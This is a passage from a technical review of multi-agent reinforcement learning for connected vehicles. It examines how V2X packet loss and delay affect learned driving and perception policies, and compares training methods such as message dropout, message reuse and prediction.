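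This is much closer to a real radio, but even a detailed channel model can make communication too easy. The slope of 21.5 dB for each tenfold increase in distance is almost the same as in the clear-path formula of the previous section, which gave almost no losses from fading at 100 m with the same transmit power. Li and Sun calculate an attenuation of 15 to 25 dB for a large vehicle, which is at least five standard deviations of X, so the random term represents minor obstruction and almost never a truck. As written, the formula also doesn't correlate successive values of X, so obstacles in the model don't cause bursts of loss.

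The last approach couples the traffic simulator to a separate communication simulator. In *Z-Merge*, Ibork, Won and Das (2026) connected the traffic simulator SUMO to Eclipse MOSAIC to enable what they call "realistic V2X communication". Their policy guides cars through a highway merge. It receives the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles over V2V, and a roadside unit supplies average speeds, traffic densities and queue lengths for three zones of the road.

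They give a range of 100 m for V2V and 500 m for V2X, but no loss rate, delay or description of the network model that MOSAIC ran. They also did not test the policy on a degraded channel. The 500 m range can cover the whole simulated road, which is 320 m long, but the mainline traffic is heavy enough to strain a real channel. A flow of 3,600 vehicles per hour in each lane, at the system's average speed of about 23 m/s, would put about 43 vehicles on each kilometer of lane. That is slightly more than the density at which Abrar and colleagues found about 15 percent loss even close to the receiver.

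*Z-Merge* also seems to assume that every vehicle has a radio. Unlike in the crossing studied by Fan and colleagues, every vehicle reports to the roadside unit, including the 40 percent in the main scenario that have human drivers.

The table compares these channel models using a sample of studies chosen to show the range of practice, so it cannot show how common each model is. It includes CommNet's traffic junction, from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, as an early example of perfect delivery.

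| Channel model | Study | Task | Stated range | Loss | Delay | Messages needed while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Junction on a grid | Unlimited | None | None | Yes |
| Every message arrives, with errors in testing | Zhang and colleagues | Intersection, highway | None in the problem definition | None in the problem definition | None in the problem definition | Yes |
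| Perfect inside a fixed zone | Nakka and colleagues | Highway merge | 90 m zone | None | None | Yes |
| Roadside unit sees and commands | Yu and colleagues | Intersection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for every command |
| Constant loss probability | Taghavi and Vahidi | Intersections, platoons | 100 m | 5 percent | About 50 ms | Yes |
| Path loss and fading | Xu and colleagues | Platoon | Depends on signal strength | Depends on signal strength | Varies | Yes |
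| Coupled communication simulator | Ibork and colleagues | Highway merge | 100 m V2V, 500 m V2X | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

All seven systems need messages while driving, so the channel matters beyond training. Only *MARL-CC* gives a loss rate that another researcher could copy directly. The stated ranges are also hard to compare with measurements because, unlike in the road tests, a fixed radius of 100 m means that a car receives every message at 99 m and none at 101 m.

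A method's name can also mislead readers about how realistic the channel is. *Z-Merge* uses a communication simulator, the most realistic-sounding method in the table, but gives less information about its channel than *MARL-CC* gives about its simpler model, so a reader cannot tell whether the policy ran with 20 percent loss or none.

### What researchers say about the field

Xu and colleagues write that "the vast majority" of MARL studies of platoons assume ideal V2V communication, without delay or packet loss. They mention one exception, a method that accounts for delay. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that most reinforcement learning methods designed for safety assume accurate information about the state of the traffic.

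Both groups propose a remedy, so they have a reason to stress the gap, and neither gives a count. Hua and colleagues, who wrote a survey, have less reason to stress it. They conclude that existing work on CAVs often overlooks communication costs and noisy environments. They also warn that simulations may miss network delay, computing time and the need to synchronize the vehicles' clocks.

Their summary tables allow a rough check. They list 24 studies of platoons, lane changes, merging, intersections and traffic signals, with the performance measures each one used. Only two entries include a measure of the radio link. One lists the probability of delivering V2V packets, for a study in which the agents learn to manage the radio links themselves. The other lists message success and communication delay. The remaining 22 entries list measures such as travel time, collisions, comfort and fuel use.

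This tally shows that researchers seldom reported how well the channel worked, which makes it hard to judge their results against a real radio. It doesn't show that 22 studies used a perfect channel, because researchers can simulate packet loss and still report only collisions, and four of the 24 studies are about controlling traffic signals instead of cars.

The available software may encourage this. Hua and colleagues compare eight driving and traffic simulators by features such as vehicle dynamics, pedestrians, visual rendering and custom maps, but not by radio communication. A researcher who picks a simulator from such a list gets traffic and sometimes realistic physics, but has to add the channel separately.

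### When a perfect channel is a reasonable choice

It makes sense to start with a perfect channel because coordination is difficult to learn even when every message arrives. A perfect channel also makes failed experiments easier to diagnose, since the radio cannot be the reason that cars do not learn to merge.

A perfect channel also gives a useful upper limit on performance. If a policy works well when the channel loses 30 percent of messages at random, cars on a perfect channel could achieve the same result by randomly discarding 30 percent of the messages they receive. The best policy for the perfect channel must therefore be at least as good as the best one for the lossy channel. This comparison applies only to the best policies, so it can't be used to predict how a particular policy trained on perfect messages will behave when some go missing.

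Computing time is another argument for simplifying the channel, because reinforcement learning needs a great deal of simulated driving. Nakka and colleagues trained for 15,000 runs of up to 500 steps each. *MARL-CC* mainly uses 20 cars, 500 steps and 20,000 runs. Twenty cars have 380 links, so one training session could involve up to 3.8 billion link outcomes. Calculating the time slot, signal strength and interference for each packet would slow training considerably. But drawing one random number per link takes very little computation, and even the burst model only adds a record of whether each link is in its good or bad state. Computing time is therefore a much better reason to leave out a detailed network simulator than to leave out packet loss.

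The assumption does no harm when only the critic uses the information, because packet loss on the road cannot affect it. The assumption also matters less when a car can measure the same thing itself. In the merging study, radar could supply two of the four copied numbers, the position and speed of the car directly ahead. The other two describe a car on a different road, where a barrier or a truck may block the view.

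Missing a few broadcasts is also fairly safe when the information changes slowly. Eight of the 42 inputs in *Z-Merge* are averages, densities and queue lengths for whole zones of the road. These change little in half a second, so a car could miss several broadcasts and still have a useful picture of the traffic. The same gap in the data about a neighboring car could hide the start of hard braking.

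How realistic it is to assume a perfect channel also depends on distance and traffic. Short links worked well in Boban's road tests, so the perfect channel that Nakka and colleagues assumed may be close to reality in a 90 m merging zone with a clear view and few other transmitters, but it may not be in dense traffic.

The assumption is hardest to defend when a study uses it to measure the value of communication. With 60 percent automated vehicles, *Z-Merge* merged 93 percent of ramp vehicles successfully, compared with 83 percent for a method that combines lane changes and gap control but lacks information about other zones. Ibork and colleagues attribute the advantage to that information. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the ten-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the messages contributed. The study doesn't state a loss rate or test a worse channel, so nobody can tell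 how much of the gap would remain on a real road.

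## Why a policy trained on a perfect channel can fail on a lossy one

A policy can do worse on a lossy channel for two reasons. Some information never arrives, which would handicap any policy. The policy may also react badly to the gaps because no messages were lost during training. Retraining can correct only the second problem.

### Information cost and mismatch cost

Let J_0(π) be the expected total reward of policy π on a perfect channel, and J_p(π) its expected total reward on a channel that loses a share p of the messages. Here π stands for the policies of all the cars together. Let π_0 be the best policy for the perfect channel and π_p the best one for the lossy channel. If the cars use π_0 on the lossy channel, their reward drops by J_0(π_0) − J_p(π_0). This drop is the sum of two parts:

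information cost = J_0(π_0) − J_p(π_p)

mismatch cost = J_p(π_p) − J_p(π_0).

Neither part can be negative, because the best policy for a perfect channel does at least as well on that channel as the best policy for a lossy channel does on the lossy one, as the previous section explained, and π_p is by definition at least as good as π_0 on the lossy channel. Retraining on the lossy channel can in principle remove the mismatch cost, but the information cost remains.

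In a simple example, car A goes or yields at a crossing with equal probability and tells car B which it will do. B's reward is 1 if it goes when A yields, -10 if both go, and 0 if B stops. If every message arrives, B goes exactly when A yields and earns an average reward of 0.5.

Now suppose the channel loses a share p of the messages and B treats silence as "A yields". B still earns its 0.5 from the encounters in which A yields. But A goes in the other half, and in a share p of those B receives no message and drives into A's path. This lowers B's average reward by 0.5 × p × 10, to 0.5 − 5p.

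If B stops on silence instead, it only misses some chances to go, and it averages 0.5 − 0.5p. Stopping is the best response to silence, because going would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 on average. So of the total drop of 5p, 0.5p is unavoidable and 4.5p comes from mismatch.

When 10 percent of messages are lost, a car B that goes when it receives no message earns an average reward of 0. A car with no radio could earn the same by always stopping, so communication no longer gives this B any advantage. If B instead stops when it receives no message, it still averages 0.45.

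Silence never occurs on a perfect channel, so both versions of B earn exactly 0.5. Training therefore doesn't favor either version, and good results there don't reveal the problem. The right response to silence also depends on how often A yields. If A yielded in more than 10 of every 11 encounters, B would earn a higher average reward by going on silence.

With real neural networks, researchers can only estimate how much of the performance drop comes from mismatch and how much from lost information, because training rarely finds the best policy. They can use a policy trained on the lossy channel in place of π_p, but if that policy is mediocre, they will attribute some of the drop from mismatch to lost information.

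### What fills the gap

A neural network usually needs a number in every input, so the program has to fill in a value for a missing message. If it uses zeros, as the formal model does, they may look like real data. If 1 means "go" and 0 means "yield" in the example, filling gaps with 0 turns every lost message into "A yields", which produces the worse version of B even though nobody chose it. If the message contains a relative position and a speed, zeros describe a stationary car at the receiver's exact position.

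Zeros also distort combined messages. Each car in CommNet receives the average of the others' vectors. If three of nine vectors go missing and count as zeros, the average shrinks by about a third, and values that small may never have occurred in training. An extra input that marks a message as missing helps only if some messages were missing during training. Otherwise the marker never changes, so the network can't learn how to use it.

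*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as a shift in the input distribution. Its system shares feature maps that a neural network extracts from sensor data. Severe packet loss leaves the received maps mostly empty, so their statistics differ from those of the complete maps used in training.

Another option is to keep the last valid record. This works while the record is fresh, but a policy trained on a perfect channel has only seen fresh records. In the example, acting on an old "yield" benefits B on average only if the chance that A has since switched to "go" is below 1 in 11 (about 9 percent). If A has a 2 percent chance of reversing its decision every tenth of a second, the chance that it has switched exceeds this limit once the message is half a second old. From that age on, B would have to stop, but it did not learn to do so in training.

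*Fresh, Not Full* (2026) measures how old data degrades shared perception, in which vehicles exchange sensor information to detect objects. Detection accuracy fell from 70.3 to 54.4 on a 100-point scale when messages traveled over C-V2X links instead of arriving without delay. Accuracy was still 54.4 with an additional 20 percent packet loss, so delay caused nearly all of the drop on those links.

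*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to fill the gap left by lost messages. The researchers used perfect links to train teams for battles in the video game StarCraft, froze the policies, and then deleted 90 percent of the messages at random. At that rate, a run of losses lasts ten steps on average. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 battles that each team won.

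| Battle | Perfect link | Lost messages left out | Last message reused | Lost messages predicted | All messages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (8 units) | 81.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z (5 units) | 80.8 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 79.3 | 50.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z (3 units) | 93.0 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 units) | 39.3 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 30.1 | 2.5 |
| corridor (6 units) | 57.9 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 6.1 |

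Reusing the last message was clearly worse than leaving the gap empty in two of the five battles, and in 5m_vs_6m it was worse than withholding every message. Poor predictions can do even more harm. When the teams filled gaps with predictions from a model that was already part of their policy, they won less often in all five battles than when they left the gaps empty.

The predictions in the table come from Herald, a separate module that Hu and colleagues trained for this loss rate. In the corridor battle, the win rate fell by 44 percentage points when lost messages were left out, but by only about 5 with Herald. The few messages that arrived, together with what the units could see, therefore held enough information to win most of the battles that the team won on a perfect link, so missing information does not explain most of the 44-point drop.

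The size of the drop also varied greatly by task. In 8m, the frozen team lost fewer than 8 points even with nine out of ten messages missing and no repair. The teams in the last column had learned to expect messages, so their results are not a no-communication baseline. Teams trained without messages might have done better.

Retraining may not help. Hu and colleagues tried two rival prediction modules and briefly retrained the policies together with them, for 10,000 steps, but the win rate fell to 1 percent or less.

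### Cars with different pictures of the scene

Packet loss can also leave each vehicle with a sensible plan that doesn't fit the others' plans. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) examines this problem in groups of robots. Planning methods for such groups typically assume that all robots have the same history of observations. If the robots receive different data, their joint action may not be the best one according to any robot's own data, and it can reduce performance or safety.

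Suppose two cars at a crossing give priority to whichever has waited longer. Car 1 has waited four seconds and car 2 has waited five, so car 2 should go first. But car 1's latest record of car 2 is two seconds old and shows a wait of three seconds, so car 1 ranks itself first. Car 2 has an up-to-date record of car 1 and also ranks itself first.

Even if both cars now receive each other's "go", neither gives way, because each calculates that it has priority. An earlier loss caused this conflict, and Car 1 could have avoided it by adding the record's age to the waiting time. A policy trained on a perfect channel doesn't learn to do this, because the age there is always zero.

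The sender's policy can also be mismatched to a lossy channel. A car that broadcasts "go" gets no acknowledgement. If every receiver gave way throughout training, the sender's policy had no incentive to slow down in case one didn't. Retraining only the receivers would not correct this.

### Training with full and with missing messages

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, the source of the formal model's link variable, also compares policies trained with message loss to policies trained without it, using the same test channels for both. The tests use four simple games in which agents move around a plane. In Simple_Tag, three predators with a limited view chase faster prey that follows a fixed rule. In Simple_Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Simple_Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only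 the other agent can identify. The fourth game is Simple_Adversary.

Most of the policies use MADDPG, the centralized-critic method described earlier. One version trained with full communication, one without messages, and three with message dropout, which randomly deleted 20, 50 or 80 percent of the messages. The study's proposed version, CC-MADDPG, trained with 20 percent deletion and an extra reward that encourages actions to depend on messages that arrive and not on lost ones.

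Each policy trained for four million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 25 steps on each channel. The tests used a perfect channel and two kinds of lossy channel, each with a light, a medium and a heavy setting. Losses on the Markov channel come in bursts. The distance-based channel uses a distance threshold of 5 for light loss, 3 for medium and 1 for heavy.

The table shows the average reward per episode on the perfect channel and, after the arrow, under heavy distance-based loss. Higher rewards are better, so −140 is better than −190.

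| Game | Trained with full communication | Trained with 20 percent deletion | Trained without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple_Tag | 75.9 → 1.5 | 70.3 → 68.7 | 5.2 → 71.2 |
| Simple_Spread | −138.7 → −191.9 | −145.4 → −140.9 | −194.9 → −169.6 |
| Simple_Reference | 51.0 → 4.0 | 54.4 → 52.8 | 2.4 → 41.0 |
| Simple_Adversary | −6.7 → −45.3 | −6.8 → −27.3 | −75.5 → −7.8 |

On Simple_Tag, the policy trained with full communication lost 74.4 points when tested with distance-based message loss. If the policy trained with 20 percent random deletion approximates the best policy for a lossy channel, about 7 of these points were lost to missing information and 67 to the mismatch between the training and test channels. Training with random deletion helped even though the test loss depended on distance, so the policy apparently mainly had to learn that messages can go missing.

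Training with 20 percent deletion was not enough in every environment. On Simple_Adversary, it prevented less than half of the drop, while the policy trained with 80 percent deletion lost almost nothing. Group size also mattered. With nine predators instead of three on Simple_Tag, the policy trained with 20 percent deletion fell from 77.7 to 21.0 under heavy distance-based loss, and the one trained with 50 percent fell from 68.0 to 49.0.

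Training on the exact test channel did better still. On Simple_Spread with medium distance-based loss, CC-MADDPG scored −98.0 after training on that channel and −127.6 after training with 20 percent random deletion. Training on the test channel gave the higher average score in all six comparisons, across two games and three levels of distance-based loss.

But −98.0 is also better than the −129.4 that CC-MADDPG scored on a perfect channel after training with random deletion. Comparing these scores directly would give a negative information cost, which is impossible for the best policies. At least one of these policies must have been far from the best, so the differences in score reflect the quality of training as well as the effect of the channel.

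Other reasons for caution are that these are toy games with no roads, vehicle dynamics or radio model, and that the scores vary widely. On Simple_Tag, the average score of 75.9 has a standard deviation of 65.3. If that is the variation between the 100 test episodes, the standard error of the average is about 6.5. The fall to 1.5 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 75.9 and 70.3 on the perfect channel could be chance. The experiments also used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

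The Markov channel had little effect on several tasks. Even at the heaviest setting, the policy trained with full communication fell only from −138.7 to −142.0 on Simple_Spread and from −6.7 to −7.5 on Simple_Adversary. The paper suggests that the average loss may have been too low, or the bad spells too short, and that 25 steps may be too few to show the effect. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether a policy can cope with long bursts of loss.

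The most serious problem is the no-communication baseline. A policy that neither sends nor receives messages should score about the same on every channel, but on Simple_Tag its average score rose from 5.2 on the perfect channel to 71.2 under heavy distance-based loss. Chance can't plausibly explain that increase. Either something other than the channel changed between the tests, or the baseline policy sent or received messages.

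This makes it impossible to tell how much communication helped. If 5.2 is the right baseline, full communication added about 70 points on Simple_Tag, but if 71.2 is right, it added fewer than 5. The collapse of the policy trained with full communication is still evidence of mismatch, because another policy scored 68.7 on the same test channel, but the exact split is much less reliable.

Some policies can cope with message loss even when their training included none. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested robots trained without losses in groups of four, with 50 runs for each loss rate. Their success rate declined smoothly as more messages were lost. The paper attributes this entirely to how the robots plan while moving. They choose a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again, so a missing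 message affects only a short stretch of movement. However, in an example with 95 percent loss, only one robot completed the task.

### Shared perception between vehicles

For vehicles, the clearest measurements of mismatch come from shared perception, where a car combines its own sensor data with data from others to detect objects it can't see well by itself. These experiments measure detection accuracy and don't show whether a car would crash. But they often include a car that uses only its own sensors, which shows when using messages is worse than having none.

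The usual score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one meets a threshold, which is 0.5 for the figures below unless stated otherwise. The overlap is the area or volume the boxes share, divided by the total they cover together.

In *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained several detectors on perfect links in simulated traffic. The detector CoBEVT reached an average precision (AP) of 0.914 on perfect links, compared with 0.679 for a single car, but fell to 0.089 on damaged links. The other detectors also scored far below the single car on damaged links.

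Retraining CoBEVT on damaged data raised its score on damaged links to 0.768. This recovered about four fifths of the drop, so most of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test conditions. Retraining also lowered the score on perfect links from 0.914 to 0.871. With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, the retrained detector scored 0.582 on damaged links, slightly below the single car's 0.602. A detector that ignored the messages could have matched the single car, so retraining had not removed all of the mismatch.

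In this experiment, Li and colleagues replaced a random share of the feature values with random numbers from the same range, which the detector could easily mistake for real features. Ordinary packet loss is different. Digital receivers normally check each packet for errors and discard damaged ones, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the car gets either the correct data or nothing. The fall to 0.089 shows how badly a detector can react to false data, but probably overstates the effect of missing packets.

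The same caution applies to *Coop-WD* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings from real vehicles and passed shared features through simulated radio channels. It trained the basic shared detector at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 to 20 dB, where the signal is about 30 to 100 times stronger than the noise. At 0 dB, where the two are equally strong, the detector's AP was 0.024, compared with 0.398 for a single car. Even at 20 dB it only equaled the single car, so it was a weak detector to begin with.

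Coop-WD adds two steps before the car combines the data. It compares each sender's features with the car's own and gives them a weight between 0 and 1, and then a second network removes noise. Together these steps raised the AP at 0 dB to 0.487. Weighting alone reached 0.483 and noise removal alone reached only 0.151, so nearly all the benefit at this noise level came from learning how much weight to give each sender's features.

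An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Cooperative Perception With Learning-Based V2V Communications* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a similar collapse when cars shared features. In simulations that combined path loss, fading and noise, accuracy fell from above 80 percent to about 10 percent as the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 10 to −10 dB. When cars shared raw laser measurements or finished detections instead, accuracy rose as the ratio fell over the same range. The distortion became so large that many of the received points and boxes lay outside the area the sensors could cover, so the system filtered them out and relied more on the car's own sensors.

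Missing data seems to do less harm than false data. Yang and colleagues trained detectors with complete messages, then randomly deleted 90 percent of the shared feature map. They used two real-world data sets and measured AP on a 100-point scale, averaged over object classes or distance ranges. On DAIR-V2X, where a vehicle cooperates with roadside sensors, a vehicle working alone scored 59.3. With the losses, six of the seven existing detectors scored between 60.9 and 66.2, including CoBEVT with 63.6, while the seventh fell to 43.2. On V2XREAL, four of the seven stayed above the 33.6 scored by a vehicle working alone.

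Large messages explain part of this. Five of the detectors normally share 8 megabytes at a time, so about 800 kilobytes remain after 90 percent loss, and neighboring parts of a feature map often contain similar information. When Yang and colleagues cut the messages to 128 kilobytes, all five scored lower. Their own system, LR-V2X, uses messages of that size and reconstructs the missing parts with help from the receiver's own view, but it still fell from 76.2 to 66.9 on DAIR-V2X. Missing parts of a map are also easier to fill in than a whole missing message, because losing the whole message leaves the receiver with nothing from that sender for the current moment.

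*Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (Ren, Lei et al., 2023) tested cooperative detectors while dropping entire messages at rates from 0 to 90 percent. Every cooperative detector became less accurate as the drop rate increased, and some that did well without losses, such as V2VNet and V2X-ViT, declined quickly. The paper's own system, V2X-INCOP, predicts the missing information from the combined features of the previous three time steps. Averaged over the drop rates, it improved on single-vehicle perception by up to 14.06 percent on OPV2V, 13.9 percent on V2X-Sim and 12.07 percent on DAIR-V2X.

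Those gains come from training as well as from the memory of earlier messages. V2X-INCOP was trained with interruptions, at drop rates of up to 20 percent at first and then over a steadily wider range. When its components were added one at a time, both the memory and this gradual training helped. Looking back further than three steps added little, which suggests that memory alone can't make up for a long outage.

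## Training methods for lost messages

A policy trained on a perfect channel hasn't learned to act without a message. Developers can teach it to do so by deleting messages during training, or they can leave the policy unchanged and replace each missing message with an old one or a prediction. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2022, and newer work mainly refines them. Researchers have tested nearly all of them in simple games, so the results are better evidence of how the methods work than of how safe a car using them would be.

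### Message dropout

*Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) introduced the best-known way of training with missing messages. Each agent uses a neural network, called a Q-network, to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's input has one block for the agent's own observation and one for each sender's message.

The agents first act with every message available and store each step in a replay memory. The training program then draws random steps from this memory. In each step, it sets each sender's entire message to zero with probability p, independently of the other messages, and then updates the network. It never deletes the agent's own observation. With two senders and p = 0.2, the network receives both messages 64 percent of the time, exactly one 32 percent of the time and neither 4 percent.

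Deleting whole blocks resembles packet loss, where a message arrives complete or not at all. It also worked better than deleting single numbers within messages.

After training, Kim and colleagues multiply the weights on the message inputs by 1 − p. During training, the block of message inputs is zero in a share p of cases, so a message value m with weight w contributes (1 − p)·w·m on average. Without the correction, this contribution would rise to w·m once every message arrived.

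The correction therefore assumes that the channel is perfect after training. If the real channel loses a share q of the messages, the average contribution falls to (1 − p)·(1 − q)·w·m. With p and q both at 0.3, that is 0.49·w·m, compared with 0.7·w·m in training. When the real loss rate equals the training rate, leaving the weights unchanged makes more sense, because the inputs then match those in training.

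The main test was a pursuit game in which six or eight agents try to surround two evaders on a grid. Dropout improved performance even on a perfect channel, with the number of captures peaking at a p of around 0.2 to 0.3. With eight agents, the network trained without dropout did worse than the no-communication baseline because the large number of inputs made learning difficult. Deleting messages can't improve the best policy for a perfect channel, so training without dropout must have stopped well short of that policy.

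Kim and colleagues then broke links after training and replaced the missing messages with zeros. With half the links broken, the agents trained with dropout beat both the ordinary agents and the no-communication baseline. With all links broken, they still beat the ordinary agents, but the baseline did best. A car that has lost all its links might therefore do better by switching to a policy trained without messages.

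One weakness is that the agents always act with full messages during training. Messages are deleted only when the network learns from stored steps, so the agents get little practice at recovering from situations caused by missing messages. For example, a car that misses a message about braking may end up too close to the car ahead, but this will seldom happen in the simulated drives used for training.

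### How much to delete

In the pursuit game, any p between 0.2 and 0.5 gave similar results. Other experiments were much more sensitive to the loss rate. In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*, Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020) trained a StarCraft team on a simulated wireless channel that lost 1.5 percent of messages. On one map, the team won 60 percent of its battles at that loss rate but only 2 percent at 15.6 percent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* argues that earlier methods for lossy channels are mostly limited to specific scenarios.

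The obvious method is to train agents on many loss rates. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) drew the rate at random between 0 and 1 in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. This worked in several games, but in a foraging game with MAPPO the agents scored 0.02, while agents that never communicated scored 0.36. Heavy loss apparently kept them from learning the task at all. It may be safer to start with light loss and widen the range gradually, as Ren and colleagues did for shared perception.

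The length of simulated outages also matters. Kim and colleagues draw a new set of deletions for each stored step and apply it to that step and the next one, so no simulated outage lasts longer than two steps. That is enough for a network without memory, which processes each step separately, but a policy that remembers earlier messages needs to train on longer outages, such as those generated by the Gilbert-Elliott model.

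Training with message loss can also make a system perform slightly worse when every message arrives, as it did for the detector that Li and colleagues retrained. Training at moderate p did not have this effect in the pursuit game.

### Keeping the last message

Zhang and colleagues proposed Temporal Message Control (TMC), which reduces the number of messages and lets each receiver reuse old ones. A sender transmits only if its new message differs enough from the last one it sent, or if more than six steps have passed since then. The receiver stores the latest message from each sender and discards it if no newer one arrives within six steps.

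Each message contains one number per possible action. The receiver adds the stored messages to its own estimates,

Q_total(a) = Q_own(a) + sum of the stored messages' values for a,

and takes the action with the highest total. Old messages can easily tip a close decision. In one of the paper's examples, a sender's message changes from (2.3, 2.8, 0.2) to (2.4, 2.7, 0.2), which is too small a change to transmit. With the old message, the receiver's second action leads by 2.9 to 2.8. With the new one, the first action would lead by the same margin.

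TMC therefore adds two terms to the usual training objective. One penalizes messages that change a lot over a few steps, which makes old messages a better substitute for new ones. The other rewards a wide gap between the best action and the second best, so that small errors are less likely to change the decision. Training involves no packet loss.

To test TMC, Zhang and colleagues sent packets between two small computers through a Wi-Fi access point while other traffic competed for the channel. They fitted a Markov model of burst loss to the recordings, with average losses of 1.5, 8.2 and 15.6 percent, and used it to delete messages in StarCraft battles. At the highest loss rate, two rival methods, SchedNet and VBC, won no battles on any of the four maps. TMC had the best overall results at every loss rate.

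Only TMC kept old messages, so this test did not isolate the effect of the new training objective. The other methods replaced lost messages with zeros, and nobody tested them with the same buffer. But a separate measurement suggests that training for smooth messages helped. With the smoothing penalty, 65 percent of lost messages were almost the same as the last one delivered, rising to 93 percent among those sent within the expiry time.

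### Old values, zeros and age

For physical quantities, the last valid record is usually a much better guess than zero. Suppose the car ahead is 40 m away, the gap is closing at 5 m/s, and no message arrives for half a second. Filling in zero puts the distance off by almost 40 m, while keeping the last record puts it off by 2.5 m. If the receiver has the record's age, it can subtract that 2.5 m from the recorded distance. The remaining error is about 0.4 m if the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² throughout the half second.

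Learned vectors don't allow this kind of correction, so keeping the last one helps mainly over short gaps. Hu and colleagues, who study loss rates from 60 percent to above 90 percent, consider a stored message of little use in the long outages that result. This is consistent with the TMC results, which come from much lighter loss. If losses are independent, the chance of losing six messages in a row at 90 percent loss is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so a buffer like TMC's would be empty about half the time. At 15.6 percent loss, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

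An expiry time uses age crudely, because a message counts fully until it expires and then not at all. A policy that receives the age as an input can learn to rely on a message less as it gets older, if training included old messages. DCT-MARL, the platoon method by Xu and colleagues, includes the delay in the policy's input and also learns which links to use.

An agent can also keep its own plan instead of the others' messages. The robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* start from the plan they made in earlier steps whenever messages are missing. This keeps their motion steady, but the old plan doesn't include what the other robots have decided since.

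### Predicting what is missing

Santos and colleagues developed MARO (multi-agent observation sharing under communication dropout), which predicts missing observations. Each agent's policy uses the whole group's observations. A separate network with memory learns to predict how each agent's observation will change in one step. During execution, each agent runs its own copy of this network. The agent adds the predicted changes to its previous estimate of the group's observations, replaces predictions with any real observations that have arrived, and passes the result to its policy.

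The tests covered six small games and four learning algorithms. For each episode, the researchers drew a communication level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a given observation arrives. MARO matched or beat every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations of game and algorithm. Both clear exceptions were in the foraging game. The table shows average scores (higher is better). IQL and QMIX are methods based on Q-networks.

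| Game and algorithm | No messages | Zeros, trained without loss | Message dropout | MARO | MARO, also trained with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadXY-2, MAPPO | −212.6 | −221.5 | −181.1 | −161.2 | −159.6 |
| HearSee, MAPPO | −70.5 | −82.2 | −32.4 | −31.4 | −28.7 |
| Foraging, IQL | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

In all four rows, agents that trained on perfect messages and then received zeros in place of missing ones did worse than agents that never communicated. MARO's policies also trained on perfect messages, so its much better scores in the first two rows come from its predictions.

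In the foraging game, MARO did poorly at low communication levels. Santos and colleagues suspected this was because the policy had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions, so they deleted observations during training as well and filled the gaps with MARO's own predictions. With QMIX, this raised the score from 0.44 to 0.60, level with message dropout. The original version did better in some other combinations, so they recommend choosing between the two versions of MARO for each task.

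Prediction was easier in these tests than it would be on a road, for two reasons. Every episode began with full communication, so each agent started with an accurate picture of the group. On a road, a car approaching a junction with a blocked view may not yet have received any message from the car around the corner, so it would have nothing to predict from. The group also stayed the same throughout each episode, while cars on a road constantly come and go.

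The choice of games also favored communication. Santos and colleagues left out several standard games because sharing observations did not help in them, even over a perfect channel. In HearSee, by contrast, one agent knows where the target is but not its own position, and the other sees both agents but not the target.

*Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, by Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), changes which examples MARO's predictor learns from most. Early in training, agents make many random moves that they later abandon, and a predictor that learns from all of them equally spends effort on behavior that will not occur in use. The new version gives each example the weight

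max(0, 1 + λ·A),

rescaled so that the weights average 1. Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average, and λ sets how strongly it counts. With λ = 0.5, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 1.5, and an advantage of −2 or less removes the example altogether.

The gains came mainly when fewer than 40 percent of observations arrived. In games where the original MARO collapsed under heavy message loss, average returns rose by more than 20 percent and their variance fell by about 65 percent. Where the original already did well, the two versions performed similarly. This weighting could be a drawback for driving, because a predictor that learns little from bad outcomes may also be poor at predicting another car's mistakes.

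MARO's policy can't distinguish a prediction from a real observation. Herald, the module by Hu and colleagues, attaches a confidence estimate to each prediction, which limits how much weight the policy gives it. Herald first trains on recordings of successful communication with messages deleted. It then trains inside the team while messages go missing, so it also learns from situations caused by its own errors. This second stage addresses the weakness that Santos and colleagues found, but it leaves the policy unchanged.

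### Relabelling old messages

Learned messages cause another problem in training, even on a perfect channel. A replay memory contains messages from earlier in training, when the senders may have used a different code. A receiver trained on these messages can learn to interpret a code that the senders no longer use.

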